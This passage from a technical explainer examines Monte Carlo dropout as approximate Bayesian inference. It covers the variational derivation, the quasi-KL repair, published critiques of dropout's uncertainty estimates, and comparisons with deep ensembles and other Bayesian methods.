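The earlier unit, which contributes 6 or 0 with equal probability, shows the effect of averaging the error over masks. If the right answer is 4, the squared error is 4 with one mask and 16 with the other, for an average of 10. Of that 10, 1 is the squared error of the mean prediction, 3, and the other 9 is the variance between the masks. Dropout training therefore penalises spread on the training examples. It doesn't directly penalise spread on unfamiliar inputs, which gives some reason to expect more disagreement there. But this isn't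 guaranteed, because the same weights process both kinds of input.

### Weight decay as distance from the prior

The remaining term measures how far the approximating distribution is from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani give each weight a Gaussian prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/l, where l is the prior length-scale. A longer length-scale means smaller weights and a function that changes more slowly.

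They then show that the divergence from this prior is approximately

Σᵢ (p l²/2) ‖Mᵢ‖² + (l²/2) ‖mᵢ‖²

plus a constant, where ‖Mᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in layer i and ‖mᵢ‖² is the sum of its squared biases. The form makes sense. A Gaussian prior charges a weight l²/2 times its square for being away from zero. A unit's weights are away from zero only when the unit is on, so the average charge includes a factor of p. The biases have no such factor because the masks don't affect them.

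Engineers already used a nearly identical penalty, weight decay (L2 regularisation), which adds a small multiple of the squared weights to the training loss to prevent overfitting.

The result is approximate because it depends on several assumptions. To make the divergence calculable, Gal and Ghahramani replace each exact value in the dropout distribution with a narrow bell curve of width σ. They also assume that the layers have many units and that the learned weights look like draws from a bell curve, so that the narrow curves do not overlap.

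### The two objectives

Dropout training with weight decay minimises

(1/N) Σₙ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²)

Variational inference in the deep Gaussian process, after dividing by the constant τN, minimises

(1/N) Σₙ [−log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ)]/τ + Σᵢ [(p l²/(2τN)) ‖Mᵢ‖² + (l²/(2τN)) ‖mᵢ‖²]

| Role | Dropout training | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to example n under one random mask | E(yₙ, ŷₙ), the loss | Negative log-likelihood, divided by τ |
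| Penalty on the weights of layer i | λ‖Wᵢ‖² | (p l²/(2τN)) ‖Mᵢ‖² |
| Penalty on the biases of layer i | λ‖bᵢ‖² | (l²/(2τN)) ‖mᵢ‖² |

In these formulas, N is the number of training examples, yₙ is the correct output for input xₙ, and ŷₙ is the network's output under a random mask. The weight decay λ sets the strength of the penalty, ω̂ₙ is the set of weights that remain after the nth example's mask is applied, and τ is the model precision, the inverse of the noise variance.

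The first row matches for both numerical and categorical outputs. For numerical outputs, the negative log-likelihood divided by τ is half the squared error plus a constant. For categorical outputs, Gal and Ghahramani set τ to 1, so the same quotient is the standard softmax loss. The weight penalties match if λ = p l²/(2Nτ). The bias penalty lacks the factor p, so the biases would need a slightly different λ unless they have their own length-scale.

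With these settings, the two procedures lead to the same weights. An engineer who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore carried out the variational inference, whether or not they meant to. Gal writes that such a network already "is a Bayesian NN". Each run with dropout left on draws one setting of the weights from the approximate posterior, and averaging the outputs of T runs estimates the predictive distribution.

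### Finding the noise level

Solving the condition on λ for τ gives the constant that the variance formula for numerical outputs needed:

τ = p l²/(2Nλ)

Suppose a bank trains its network to predict the length of a conversation on N = 1,000 examples, with a keep probability of p = 0.9, a length-scale of l = 1 and a weight decay of λ = 0.0001. Then τ = 0.9/(2 × 1,000 × 0.0001) = 4.5, and the noise variance is 1/4.5, or about 0.22. If the network's output is in minutes, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.47 minutes, or 28 seconds.

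The identity gives only the noise level consistent with the training settings, which may differ from the actual noise in the data. If the bank collected 10,000 conversations and changed nothing else, τ would fall to 0.45 and the noise variance would rise to 2.2, although the conversations would be no less predictable. Engineers usually choose λ by trying several values on held-out data. Gal suggests choosing l the same way or setting it from a prior belief about how quickly the function changes.

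Two differences in convention can also cause mistakes. In the thesis, p is the probability of dropping a unit, so the formula has 1 − p in place of p. Putting 0.9 into that version would give τ = 0.5 and a noise variance of 2 instead of 0.22. Many software packages use the squared error without halving it, which removes the 2 from the denominator. The example then gives τ = 9 and a noise variance of 0.11.

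For an intent classifier, τ is fixed at 1, so the identity is used instead to find the prior that the weight decay implies. With the same p, N and λ, l² is about 0.22, so each weight has a prior variance of about 4.5. Training a classifier with no weight decay would imply an infinitely wide prior, which isn't a proper probability distribution.

### What the equivalence covers

Gal and Ghahramani call a dropout network "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" of the deep Gaussian process. The equivalence is between two training procedures and doesn't imply that the approximation is good. Variational inference finds the closest distribution in a chosen family, even if it is far from the true posterior, and a distribution with two possible values for each unit can't match a smooth posterior. The exact posterior of a deep Gaussian process can't be computed, so the error can't be calculated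 directly. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) is one of several works that measure the error by experiment, using simpler models as benchmarks.

The equivalence also does not make the probabilities accurate. Gal and Ghahramani state that dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated, meaning its size does not reliably match the size of the errors. They trace this to Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty depends on the covariance function the user picks. In a dropout network, the non-linear function and the prior on the weights determine the covariance function. Most engineers choose a ReLU as the non-linear function because it trains well, without considering what it implies about uncertainty far from the data.

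The result also requires dropout before every layer of weights, including the first. Gal and Ghahramani describe a network with dropout before only some layers as combining approximate Bayesian inference in those layers with single best values for the weights in the others.

### The same result without Gaussian processes

The Gaussian process is needed only to arrive at a network with Gaussian priors on its weights. The derivation can instead start with a Bayesian neural network, which has a prior on its weights by definition, and everything from the zeroed units onwards applies unchanged. Gal and Ghahramani note this briefly in the appendix to their paper. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) then set out this version for networks that process images by sliding small filters across them. Such operations don't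 necessarily have a counterpart in Gaussian processes, so this version covers more of the networks that people use.

Gal's thesis takes this approach from the start. He writes out the steps of dropout training and variational inference and finds that they differ only in a constant scale and the form of the penalty. The procedures are therefore identical if the divergence from the prior changes with the learned weights in the same way as Nτ times the weight decay penalty. Gal calls this the KL condition and shows that a Gaussian prior approximately satisfies it in a network with many hidden units.

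The thesis also extends the argument to other ways of adding noise during training. Multiplying each unit by a random number close to 1, or dropping individual weights instead of whole units, corresponds to a different approximating distribution. This makes the framework more useful but weakens the case for dropout in particular. If many kinds of noise count as approximate inference, calling a method "Bayesian" does not establish which kind gives the best uncertainty estimates.

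Researchers still use the shorter version, which treats dropout as variational inference over a network's weights. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) introduces dropout this way and applies the same framework to a method that skips whole layers at random. The Gaussian process mostly adds insight into the prior, since its covariance function describes which functions are more probable before the network is trained.

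### The undefined divergence

Both versions of the argument have a gap because the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and the prior is undefined, as Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. Ghahramani had also co-written the original argument with Gal.

The formula for the divergence contains the ratio q/p, so it is defined only if q gives no probability to any set of values that has zero probability under p. A Gaussian prior is continuous and gives every single point zero probability, but the dropout distribution puts all its probability on single points, so its divergence from the prior is undefined. Its divergence from the true posterior, which variational inference is supposed to minimise, is also undefined, because anything that has zero probability under the prior still has zero probability after the data arrive.

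Gal and Ghahramani knew of the difficulty, so they used narrow bell curves in place of exact values. They acknowledge that the divergence "blows-up" as the width σ goes to zero, but they rely on a computer's finite precision. They suggest a width of about 10⁻³³, which is so small that the machine would treat the noise as zero, while the natural logarithm of σ is a manageable −76.

We can see why this works in practice by considering a single weight and ignoring the masks. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the divergence of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ from this prior is ½(σ² + m² − 1 − ln σ²).

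| Width σ | Divergence for m = 1 | Divergence for m = 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| 10⁻³³ | 76.0 | 77.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The divergence grows without limit as the curve narrows, but moving the weight from 1 to 2 always adds 1.5 to it. Training depends only on such differences, so it reaches the same weights for any small σ.

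Gal was not satisfied with this fix, because the evidence lower bound gets looser as σ shrinks. His thesis proposes a different prior, defined only on the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent. Both distributions then consist of separate points, and the divergence is finite. But training moves weights in small continuous steps, so Gal has to return to a continuous problem to optimise them. Hron and colleagues object that he does not specify how, and that defining this step as whatever gives the desired result would risk making the argument circular.

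### The quasi-KL repair

Hron and colleagues proved that both fixes lead to the same place. As the bell curves narrow, or as the grid of permitted numbers gets finer, the divergence splits into a part that grows without limit and a part that settles down. The growing part is the same for every setting of the weights, so one can subtract it. They call what remains the quasi-KL divergence:

QKL(q, p) = average over q of log(q/p)

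This looks like the ordinary formula, but q is now the probability of a single point and p is the prior density at that point. In the example with one weight, the formula gives 1.42 for m = 1 and 2.92 for m = 2, again a difference of 1.5.

With this repair, the part of the argument about training still holds. Dropout with weight decay minimises a well-defined objective, whose gradient with respect to the weights is unchanged, and nobody has to choose a value for σ. Hron and colleagues also drop the assumptions that the learned weights look like random draws and that the sum of their squares keeps growing as layers get wider. They doubt that either holds in practice, since training changes the weights and engineers deliberately scale them to prevent such growth. For the dropout distribution, the quasi-KL contains the penalty (p l²/2)‖Mᵢ‖² exactly, in a layer of any width.

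An ordinary KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for a perfect match, so it measures how far the approximation is from its target. The quasi-KL can be negative, so it loses this meaning. For a single weight fixed at zero and a prior with l = 10, it is −1.38. An engineer who finds a low value can't conclude that the approximation is close.

The objective is also no longer a lower bound on the evidence, and one can't use it to choose the length-scale l, because for weights at zero the quasi-KL keeps falling as l grows. An engineer who tried would get ever larger values of l, which force all the weights towards zero until the network predicts the average for every input. Gal had noticed the same behaviour with the narrow bell curves and recommended choosing l on held-out data. Hron and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why this is usually necessary.

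Gal had mixed results when he used the bound to choose the dropout rate. He trained networks with four hidden layers at several rates and several fixed values of τ. When τ was 20 or 50, the rates with a higher bound also led to higher probabilities for held-out data. When τ was 10, a rate of 0.5 had a higher bound than no dropout but did worse on held-out data. Gal offered several possible explanations, including a loose bound and an unsuitable prior, but did not settle on one.

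Hron and colleagues found a second problem, in a variant called Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The problem arises when Gaussian dropout is combined with a prior that other researchers had proposed for it. That prior does not add up to a finite total, and in general neither does the resulting posterior, so the method has no valid posterior to approximate. This problem does not affect standard dropout, and the Gaussian prior that Gal and Ghahramani used gives a proper posterior.

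Hron and colleagues say the main open question is whether minimising the quasi-KL gives a sensible approximation to that posterior. They worked out one simple case, in which the target is a bell curve in several dimensions and the approximation has to lie on a flat surface with fewer dimensions. The best surface is the one along which the target varies most, which is also the answer given by principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. This is encouraging, but the posterior of a neural network lacks the bell curve's single peak and simple shape.

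## Whether the spread behaves like Bayesian uncertainty

The quasi-KL repair gives dropout training a well-defined objective, but the resulting distribution may still not resemble the posterior. Researchers can't feasibly compute the exact posterior of a large network, but they can test for two properties they would expect it to have. The posterior should narrow as training examples accumulate, so that predictions for familiar inputs vary less. Predictions should also vary more where there are no examples to constrain the function.

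### More data, same spread

Consider a model with a single weight, which multiplies its input, and N training examples that all have an input of 1 and a correct output of 1. Under dropout, the weight has its trained value m with probability p and is zero otherwise. The squared error, averaged over the masks, is

p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on m, so without weight decay the best value is m = 1. The model then predicts 1 when the mask keeps the weight and 0 when the mask drops it. The variance of these predictions is p(1 − p), or 0.09 for a keep probability of 0.9, regardless of the number of examples.

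For a model this simple, the posterior has an exact formula. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, it is

posterior variance = 1/(1 + N/0.1)

This gives 0.091 for one example, about 0.01 for ten and 0.0001 for 1,000. The dropout variance is about right for a single example and about 900 times too large for 1,000.

Adding the weight decay that the Bayesian derivation prescribes doesn't help. It lowers the best weight to 10N/(10N + 1), but by less as N grows, so the dropout variance rises slightly with more data, from 0.074 for one example to 0.088 for ten, and then approaches 0.09.

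*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) raises the objection that the spread from dropout need not shrink as data accumulate, and proves a version of it for networks of any design. Copying the whole dataset a thousand times leaves the average training loss unchanged, so with a fixed dropout rate and weight penalty, the trained weights and the spread also stay the same. A Bayesian model that treated the copies as new observations would become far more certain. The paper calls this result "somewhat contrived", since nobody trains on a thousand copies, but it isolates the cause, which is that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

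They were concerned with reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error and has to judge when to stop experimenting. Gal and Ghahramani had reported a possible symptom in their own paper. They simulated an agent that moved around a flat world, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. It chose each action by making one random pass through the network and taking the action with the highest score. Its average reward exceeded 1 within 25 batches of training, while a standard agent, which usually took the action it rated best but occasionally took a random one, needed 175. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attribute to the random moves it was still making.

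### Learning the dropout rate

One reply is that the dropout rate should not be fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept the criticism and call the behaviour at a fixed rate a "degeneracy", because the network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. Engineers who tune the rate on held-out data have to repeat the search whenever the dataset grows, and training a large vision model even once may take days.

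Concrete Dropout learns the dropout rate along with the weights, using the near-binary masks described earlier. One term in its objective pushes the rate towards 0.5, where the masks are least predictable. This term has less influence as the number of training examples grows, so in theory the rate falls to zero with unlimited data.

In a straight-line test like the one in Gal's thesis, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value as the data grew from 10 to 10,000 points. This time the learned dropout rates ended between 0.2 and 0.4. On a task of labelling street scenes, replacing a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 with learned rates raised the accuracy score only from 67.2 to 67.4, but brought the predicted uncertainty closer to the observed errors.

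A learned rate can make the spread shrink, but perhaps not at the right speed. Applying the Concrete Dropout objective to the one-weight model, with the same prior and noise as before, gives a dropout rate of about 1% for one example and about 3 × 10⁻²² for ten. The variances are 0.009 and 3 × 10⁻²², compared with exact values of 0.091 and 0.0099. The spread, which was far too large before, is now far too small. Dropping the only weight causes an error of 1, about three times the standard deviation of the noise, and ten examples make a weight of zero very implausible. The exact posterior still allows weights such as 0.95 or 1.05, but dropout can only set the weight to zero or m.

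A real network has many weights and won't collapse this abruptly, as the rates of 0.2 to 0.4 show. Still, the example illustrates Osband and colleagues' reservation about Concrete Dropout. They grant that it improves the approximation in the long run, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it does so or how far the result is from exact inference.

### Spreading the prediction over many units

The other reply is that the weights can reduce the spread even at a fixed rate, because a wide network can share a prediction among many units. Suppose that K units, each with an output of 1, replace the single weight. Training without weight decay then gives every unit the same outgoing weight, and the variance of the prediction is

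p(1 − p)K/(Kp + 1 − p)²

At p = 0.9, this is 0.09 for one unit, 0.011 for ten and 0.0001 for 1,000. Dropping one unit in ten matters little when each unit contributes a thousandth of the answer. For a fair comparison, the exact posterior in the table uses a prior that keeps the total prior variance at 1 however many units there are.

| Training examples | Exact posterior variance | Dropout, 1 unit | Dropout, 10 units | Dropout, 1,000 units |
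|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |

The reply is correct that a fixed dropout rate doesn't force a large spread. But in this model the dropout variance falls with the number of units, whereas the posterior variance falls with the number of examples. A width that gives the right variance for one dataset size would therefore give the wrong variance for others.

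The spread can also shrink too much in wide networks. Osband and other colleagues reported this earlier, in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), after fitting networks to 20 noisy points. Dropout's uncertainty fell almost to zero where there were data, and the individual passes produced spiky functions that did not look like plausible posterior samples. The researchers suspected that a large network trained for long enough might fit every training point, including the outliers, under every dropout mask. They acknowledged that some of this behaviour would also appear in other methods that assume the same noise everywhere.

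*Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes a similar collapse, in which the thinned networks all end up behaving in nearly the same way. Its game-playing agent explored using dropout, with the rate set to 0.5 to counteract the collapse. The agent did worse than the ordinary version on all four Atari games tested, and sometimes worse than random play. This result is less favorable to dropout than the one in Gal and Ghahramani's simulated world, but four games are a small sample, and exploration depends on much besides the uncertainty estimate.

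### Far from the data

The main evidence in the original paper that the spread widens away from the data is the carbon dioxide experiment, which used networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle beyond the last measurement. With ReLU units, the spread grew with distance from the data, as did the uncertainty of the Gaussian process used for comparison. With tanh units, the spread stayed bounded and was so small that Gal and Ghahramani drew the band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

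They attribute the difference to the covariance functions that the two kinds of unit correspond to. A tanh unit's output levels off at 1 or −1, while a ReLU's can grow without limit. A bounded spread isn't wrong in itself, since the uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a squared exponential covariance also levels off, at its prior value.

The growth in spread with ReLU units is weaker evidence than it looks. Far from the data, each thinned network's output is a straight line, and different masks give different slopes. If two masks give slopes of 1.8 and 2.2, their predictions move apart by 0.4 with every unit of distance. The spread would grow even if the slopes had little to do with which functions the data support. A gap in the middle of the data is a more demanding test, because the predictions have to spread apart inside the gap and come back together on the other side.

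### A gap in the middle

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran this test on artificial data. They generated points from a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, and removed every training point between −0.5 and 0.5. They then fitted a dropout network, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, with weights sampled from its posterior, to 15, 50 or 150 points.

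All three methods fitted the curve better with more points. The 95% intervals of the two Bayesian benchmarks were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and beyond the outer points. The dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout interval widened by a similar amount in all regions. In some cases it was narrower away from the data than near them.

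Djupskås and colleagues found the same pattern with two inputs. They left a circular hole in the training data, where the true surface had ripples. They fitted the Gaussian process to 500 points and the dropout network to 10,000, to make the two fits comparable on the training data. The Gaussian process had a high variance in the hole. The dropout network had the same variance there as elsewhere, even though it made large errors in the hole.

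Retraining the dropout network from different random starts changed its average predictions, but the spread stayed flat. The mean squared errors of four such networks ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. The networks disagreed most where data were scarce, so pooling their predictions produced an interval that widened in the gap, much as the Bayesian intervals did. The pooled interval resembled the benchmarks even more closely when the networks were trained without dropout. In this experiment, the widening therefore came mainly from the random starts, and the dropout masks added little. However, pooling requires several training runs, and avoiding them is one of the main attractions of dropout.

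These networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units for the curves and 124 for the surface. The carbon dioxide networks were far larger. The dropout rate was 0.15 throughout, but the inputs had no dropout, although the original derivation requires it. The Bayesian network also used tanh units while the dropout network used ReLUs, so the two models differed. Djupskås and colleagues say that fully rejecting the method would take further experiments, and they advise only caution in interpreting its uncertainty.

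### Why the gap doesn't show

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the flat spread has a mathematical explanation, which Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved. They assume that dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs. The hidden units then have the same outputs on every pass, and the masks only decide which of those outputs reach the final sum. Because the masks are independent, the variances add up:

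variance at x = Σⱼ p(1 − p)vⱼ² aⱼ(x)²

Here aⱼ(x) is the output of hidden unit j and vⱼ is its outgoing weight. A ReLU's output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises in a straight line on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upwards. A sum of such curves is convex, so between any two points it never exceeds its higher value at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of training data, it can't be more than 0.1 anywhere on the straight line between them, whatever the training, prior or dropout rate.

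The exact posterior has no such restriction. Foong and colleagues placed two clusters of points in a plane and fitted networks with 50 hidden units. As references, they used a long-running sampling method and the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. The two agreed closely, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Dropout gave about the same uncertainty in both places.

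The theorem does not hold for networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that, with two sufficiently wide hidden layers, some setting of the weights can produce almost any pattern of means and variances, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1. This supports the reply that the weights can compensate for a fixed rate. Foong and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers directly to reproduce a chosen pattern, and it did.

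Ordinary dropout training didn't find such weights. Along the line between the two clusters, the dropout standard deviation was often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't fix this. Foong and colleagues also started variational training from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, and the training removed that uncertainty. They conclude that the objective is at least part of the cause.

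The flexibility also disappears if dropout applies to the inputs. If a network has only one input feature, it receives zero whenever the mask drops that feature and gives the same output for every example, so it can't be consistently right about two examples with different answers. Foong and colleagues show that the variance then can't be small at both, however deep the network is. The original derivation requires dropout on the inputs, so it isn't covered by the proof that deep networks can represent the right uncertainty, which assumes no dropout there.

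It is less clear whether gaps of this sort matter for a chatbot. The tests used one or two input variables, so it is easy to see what lies between two clusters. An intent classifier represents a message as hundreds of numbers, and few new messages may lie directly between the ones it was trained on. The nearest equivalent to a point in such a gap is perhaps a message that combines the vocabulary of two familiar requests in a new way.

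### Is the distribution Bayesian at all?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) make a more basic criticism, about the form of the dropout distribution, in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* They call MC dropout "essentially non-Bayesian" and illustrate this with a regression model whose output is a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps along a line. They drew ten true weights from a bell curve, generated noisy observations and fitted the model with dropout on each weight. Each weight can be on or off, so dropout assigns all its probability to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. The true function was not among them, so dropout gave it a probability of zero.

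The exact posterior for this model is a ten-dimensional Gaussian, so Le Folgoc and colleagues could measure how far the dropout distribution was from it. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with between about 0.8 and 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations.

They also object to the many separate peaks of the dropout distribution, a property that Gal and Ghahramani had noted. The exact posterior in the example has one peak, while the dropout distribution has 1,024. Training chooses one set of ten weights, and the other peaks are copies of it with some weights set to zero. In the one-weight model, the peaks are at 1 and 0, although the data give no support for 0. Even when the true posterior has several peaks, dropout can't place its own correctly, because it can't move one without moving the rest.

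The zero probability is a less serious problem than the location of the peaks. Ten samples from the exact posterior would also form a finite set that almost certainly excludes the true weights, but their predictions could still vary by roughly the right amount, so an infinite divergence doesn't prove that the predictions are bad. The spread of the predictions, however, comes from the differences between the peaks. If those differences reflect the design of the method and not the data, there is little reason for the spread to match what the data leave uncertain.

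Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another reading, in which dropout changes the model by adding a random on/off switch to each weight as part of the prior. This prior favours networks with many zero weights. Training then picks a single best value for each weight but never updates the switch probabilities. This reading fits the one-weight example well, because a fixed-rate mask has the same distribution after 1,000 examples as it had before the first.

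### Can a poor posterior still rank messages?

An operator who escalates the most uncertain 10% of messages only needs to rank them by uncertainty. If dropout made every variance nine times too large, the same messages would go to a person. Much of the criticism so far concerns the size of the spread, but a uniform error in size is harmless if the operator trains the classifier once and never retrains it. The error becomes a problem if the operator retrains the classifier on more data and keeps the old threshold.

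The order could plausibly be informative because the spread measures how easily the loss of a few units changes the answer. In the example with K units, the variance was 0.09 when the prediction depended on one unit and 0.0001 when 1,000 units shared it. A classifier may well rely on many units to answer a familiar message and on few to answer an odd one. If so, odd messages would tend to have a larger spread, which would be useful for escalation whether or not the spread is Bayesian.

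If dropout's spread doesn't shrink as examples accumulate, it can also rank requests wrongly, because a dataset rarely covers every request equally. Suppose a model has one weight for a common request, with 1,000 examples, and another for a rare request, with ten. The exact posterior variance is 0.0001 for the common request and 0.0099 for the rare one, so the rare request is much less certain. Dropout without weight decay gives both a variance of 0.09. With the prescribed weight decay, the rare request gets 0.088 and the common one 0.090, which is the wrong order. In a real classifier, the requests share units, so the effect may be weaker or absent, but an operator can't assume that the order is right.

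Foong and colleagues tested how well predicted variance ranks points, using 11,934 measurements of ship propulsion systems, each with 14 features. They trained a model on five random points, added the point with the highest predicted variance, retrained, and repeated this until they had added 50. If the ranking is good, training on the chosen points should reduce test error more than training on random ones. The table gives the test errors, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1. The Gaussian process is the infinitely wide counterpart of each network.

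| Hidden layers | Dropout, highest variance | Dropout, random points | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by their dropout uncertainty was much worse than choosing them at random. In deeper networks it made little difference, apart from an improvement of about 10% with three layers. The Gaussian process cut its error by a factor of three or more. Foong and colleagues found that the one-layer dropout failures arose because uncertainty didn't fall in clusters that had already been sampled heavily. This spoiled the ranking and led to still more points being chosen from those clusters.

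This dataset is an unfavourable case, because Foong and colleagues picked it after seeing such methods fail on it. They note that earlier studies often found an improvement over random selection. Choosing training data is also harder than escalation in one respect, because each bad choice affects the next model, while a needless escalation leaves the classifier unchanged.

Nearly all these tests also involve predicting a number, where the spread between passes is the only part of the uncertainty that varies between inputs if the noise is constant. With an intent classifier, predictive entropy can rank messages sensibly even if the passes agree completely, in which case dropout contributes nothing. To find out whether the extra passes help, an operator has to compare the dropout ranking with the ranking from a single ordinary pass, using messages whose correct labels are known.

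## What it costs compared with full Bayesian neural networks

Monte Carlo dropout is popular largely because an engineer whose network already has dropout can get uncertainty scores from it without retraining it or storing anything extra. But each message then needs T passes through the network, which take about as much computation as T samples from a full Bayesian neural network, and often more than the five or so passes of a deep ensemble.

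### Training, memory and prediction

The table gives the approximate computing resources each method needs for a network with n weights. T is the number of random passes or sampled sets of weights per prediction, M is the number of networks in an ensemble, and S is the number of samples kept from a long sampling run.

| Method | Training | Numbers to store | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
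| Single network | 1 run | n | 1 pass |
| MC dropout | 1 run | n | T passes |
| Deep ensemble | M runs | Mn | M passes |
| Variational inference, separate variances | 1 longer run | 2n | T passes |
| Variational inference, full covariance | 1 run, infeasible for large n | About n²/2 | T passes, plus about n²/2 operations per sample |
| Laplace approximation | 1 run, plus measuring the curvature of the loss | 2n to about n²/2 | T passes |
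| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Often thousands of sweeps through the training data per sample | Sn | S passes |

Variational inference with separate variances learns a mean and a variance for every weight. Gal and Ghahramani objected that this doubles the number of parameters and slows convergence. The method also treats the weights as independent. A full covariance matrix avoids that assumption but needs an entry for every pair of weights. For the digit-reading network with 65 million weights, that would be about 2 × 10¹⁵ numbers, or more than 8 million gigabytes.

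The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and fits a bell curve to the posterior around its weights. The curve is narrow where a small change in a weight raises the loss sharply. The full version has the same storage problem, so engineers simplify it. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) cites uses of two simplifications. The diagonal version ignores the links between weights, and KFAC builds each layer's covariance from two small matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, KFAC stores about 1.2 million numbers instead of 174 billion.

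A full Bayesian network doesn't always take longer to train than an ensemble. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) timed models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. With plenty of data, two kinds of Bayesian network took 0.9 and 1.2 hours to train, while an ensemble of five took 1.3 hours, or about 16 minutes per member. The difference was larger in prediction, where the Bayesian networks took 0.64 and 0.71 seconds on the test set, with 20 samples each, and the ensemble took 0.03 seconds.

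### The ten-dataset benchmark

The original evidence that dropout could compete with proper Bayesian methods came from tests on ten public datasets, covering subjects such as house prices and concrete strength. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with an established form of variational inference (VI) and with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which keeps a bell curve for each weight and updates it as the data arrive. The networks had one hidden layer, usually of 50 units. The table shows results for three of the datasets. Lower error is better, and so is higher log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a method gave to the right answer.

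| Dataset | Error, VI | Error, PBP | Error, dropout | Log-likelihood, VI | Log-likelihood, PBP | Log-likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Naval Propulsion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.80 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

Dropout had the highest log-likelihood on all ten datasets and had or tied for the lowest error on nine. Some margins were small. On Boston Housing, dropout's error was 0.04 lower than PBP's, with standard errors of nearly 0.2 for both.

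Dropout took longer than probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) when the search for good settings was included. On the Naval Propulsion dataset, dropout took 276 seconds with the search and 95 without it, against 220 for PBP. On Kin8nm, it took 188 seconds with the search and 65 without it, against 156 for PBP. Gal and Ghahramani called the run times comparable, which seems fair.

They had limited the training to keep the times similar, and in October 2016 they added results for networks trained ten times longer. The error on Yacht Hydrodynamics fell from 1.11 to 0.72. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that researchers had claimed several new methods beat dropout by comparing fully trained networks with the time-limited dropout figures. After full training and tuning, dropout's error on a dataset about the energy efficiency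 of buildings fell from 1.66 to 0.54. Dropout then had a higher log-likelihood than PBP-MV, the best of the newer methods, on four of nine datasets and a lower one on five.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were tiny, and the test examples were drawn at random from the same dataset as the training examples, so the benchmark is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Naval Propulsion is also the ship dataset on which Foong and colleagues later found that dropout's variance was a poor guide to choosing training points. Dropout could evidently score well on average on this dataset and still rank individual points badly.

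### Deep ensembles

The main rival to dropout appeared within a year or so and isn't derived from Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several copies of a network, usually five, each from different random starting weights and on the whole training set in a different random order. To classify an input, they averaged the copies' softmax probabilities. Giving each copy a different random sample of the data, as is common with other kinds of ensemble, made the results worse.

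Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that ensembles matched or significantly outperformed dropout. A plausible reason is that separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions, whereas every dropout pass is a variation on one solution. An engineer can train the networks in parallel, but still needs enough computation to train all of them, and needs it again at every retraining.

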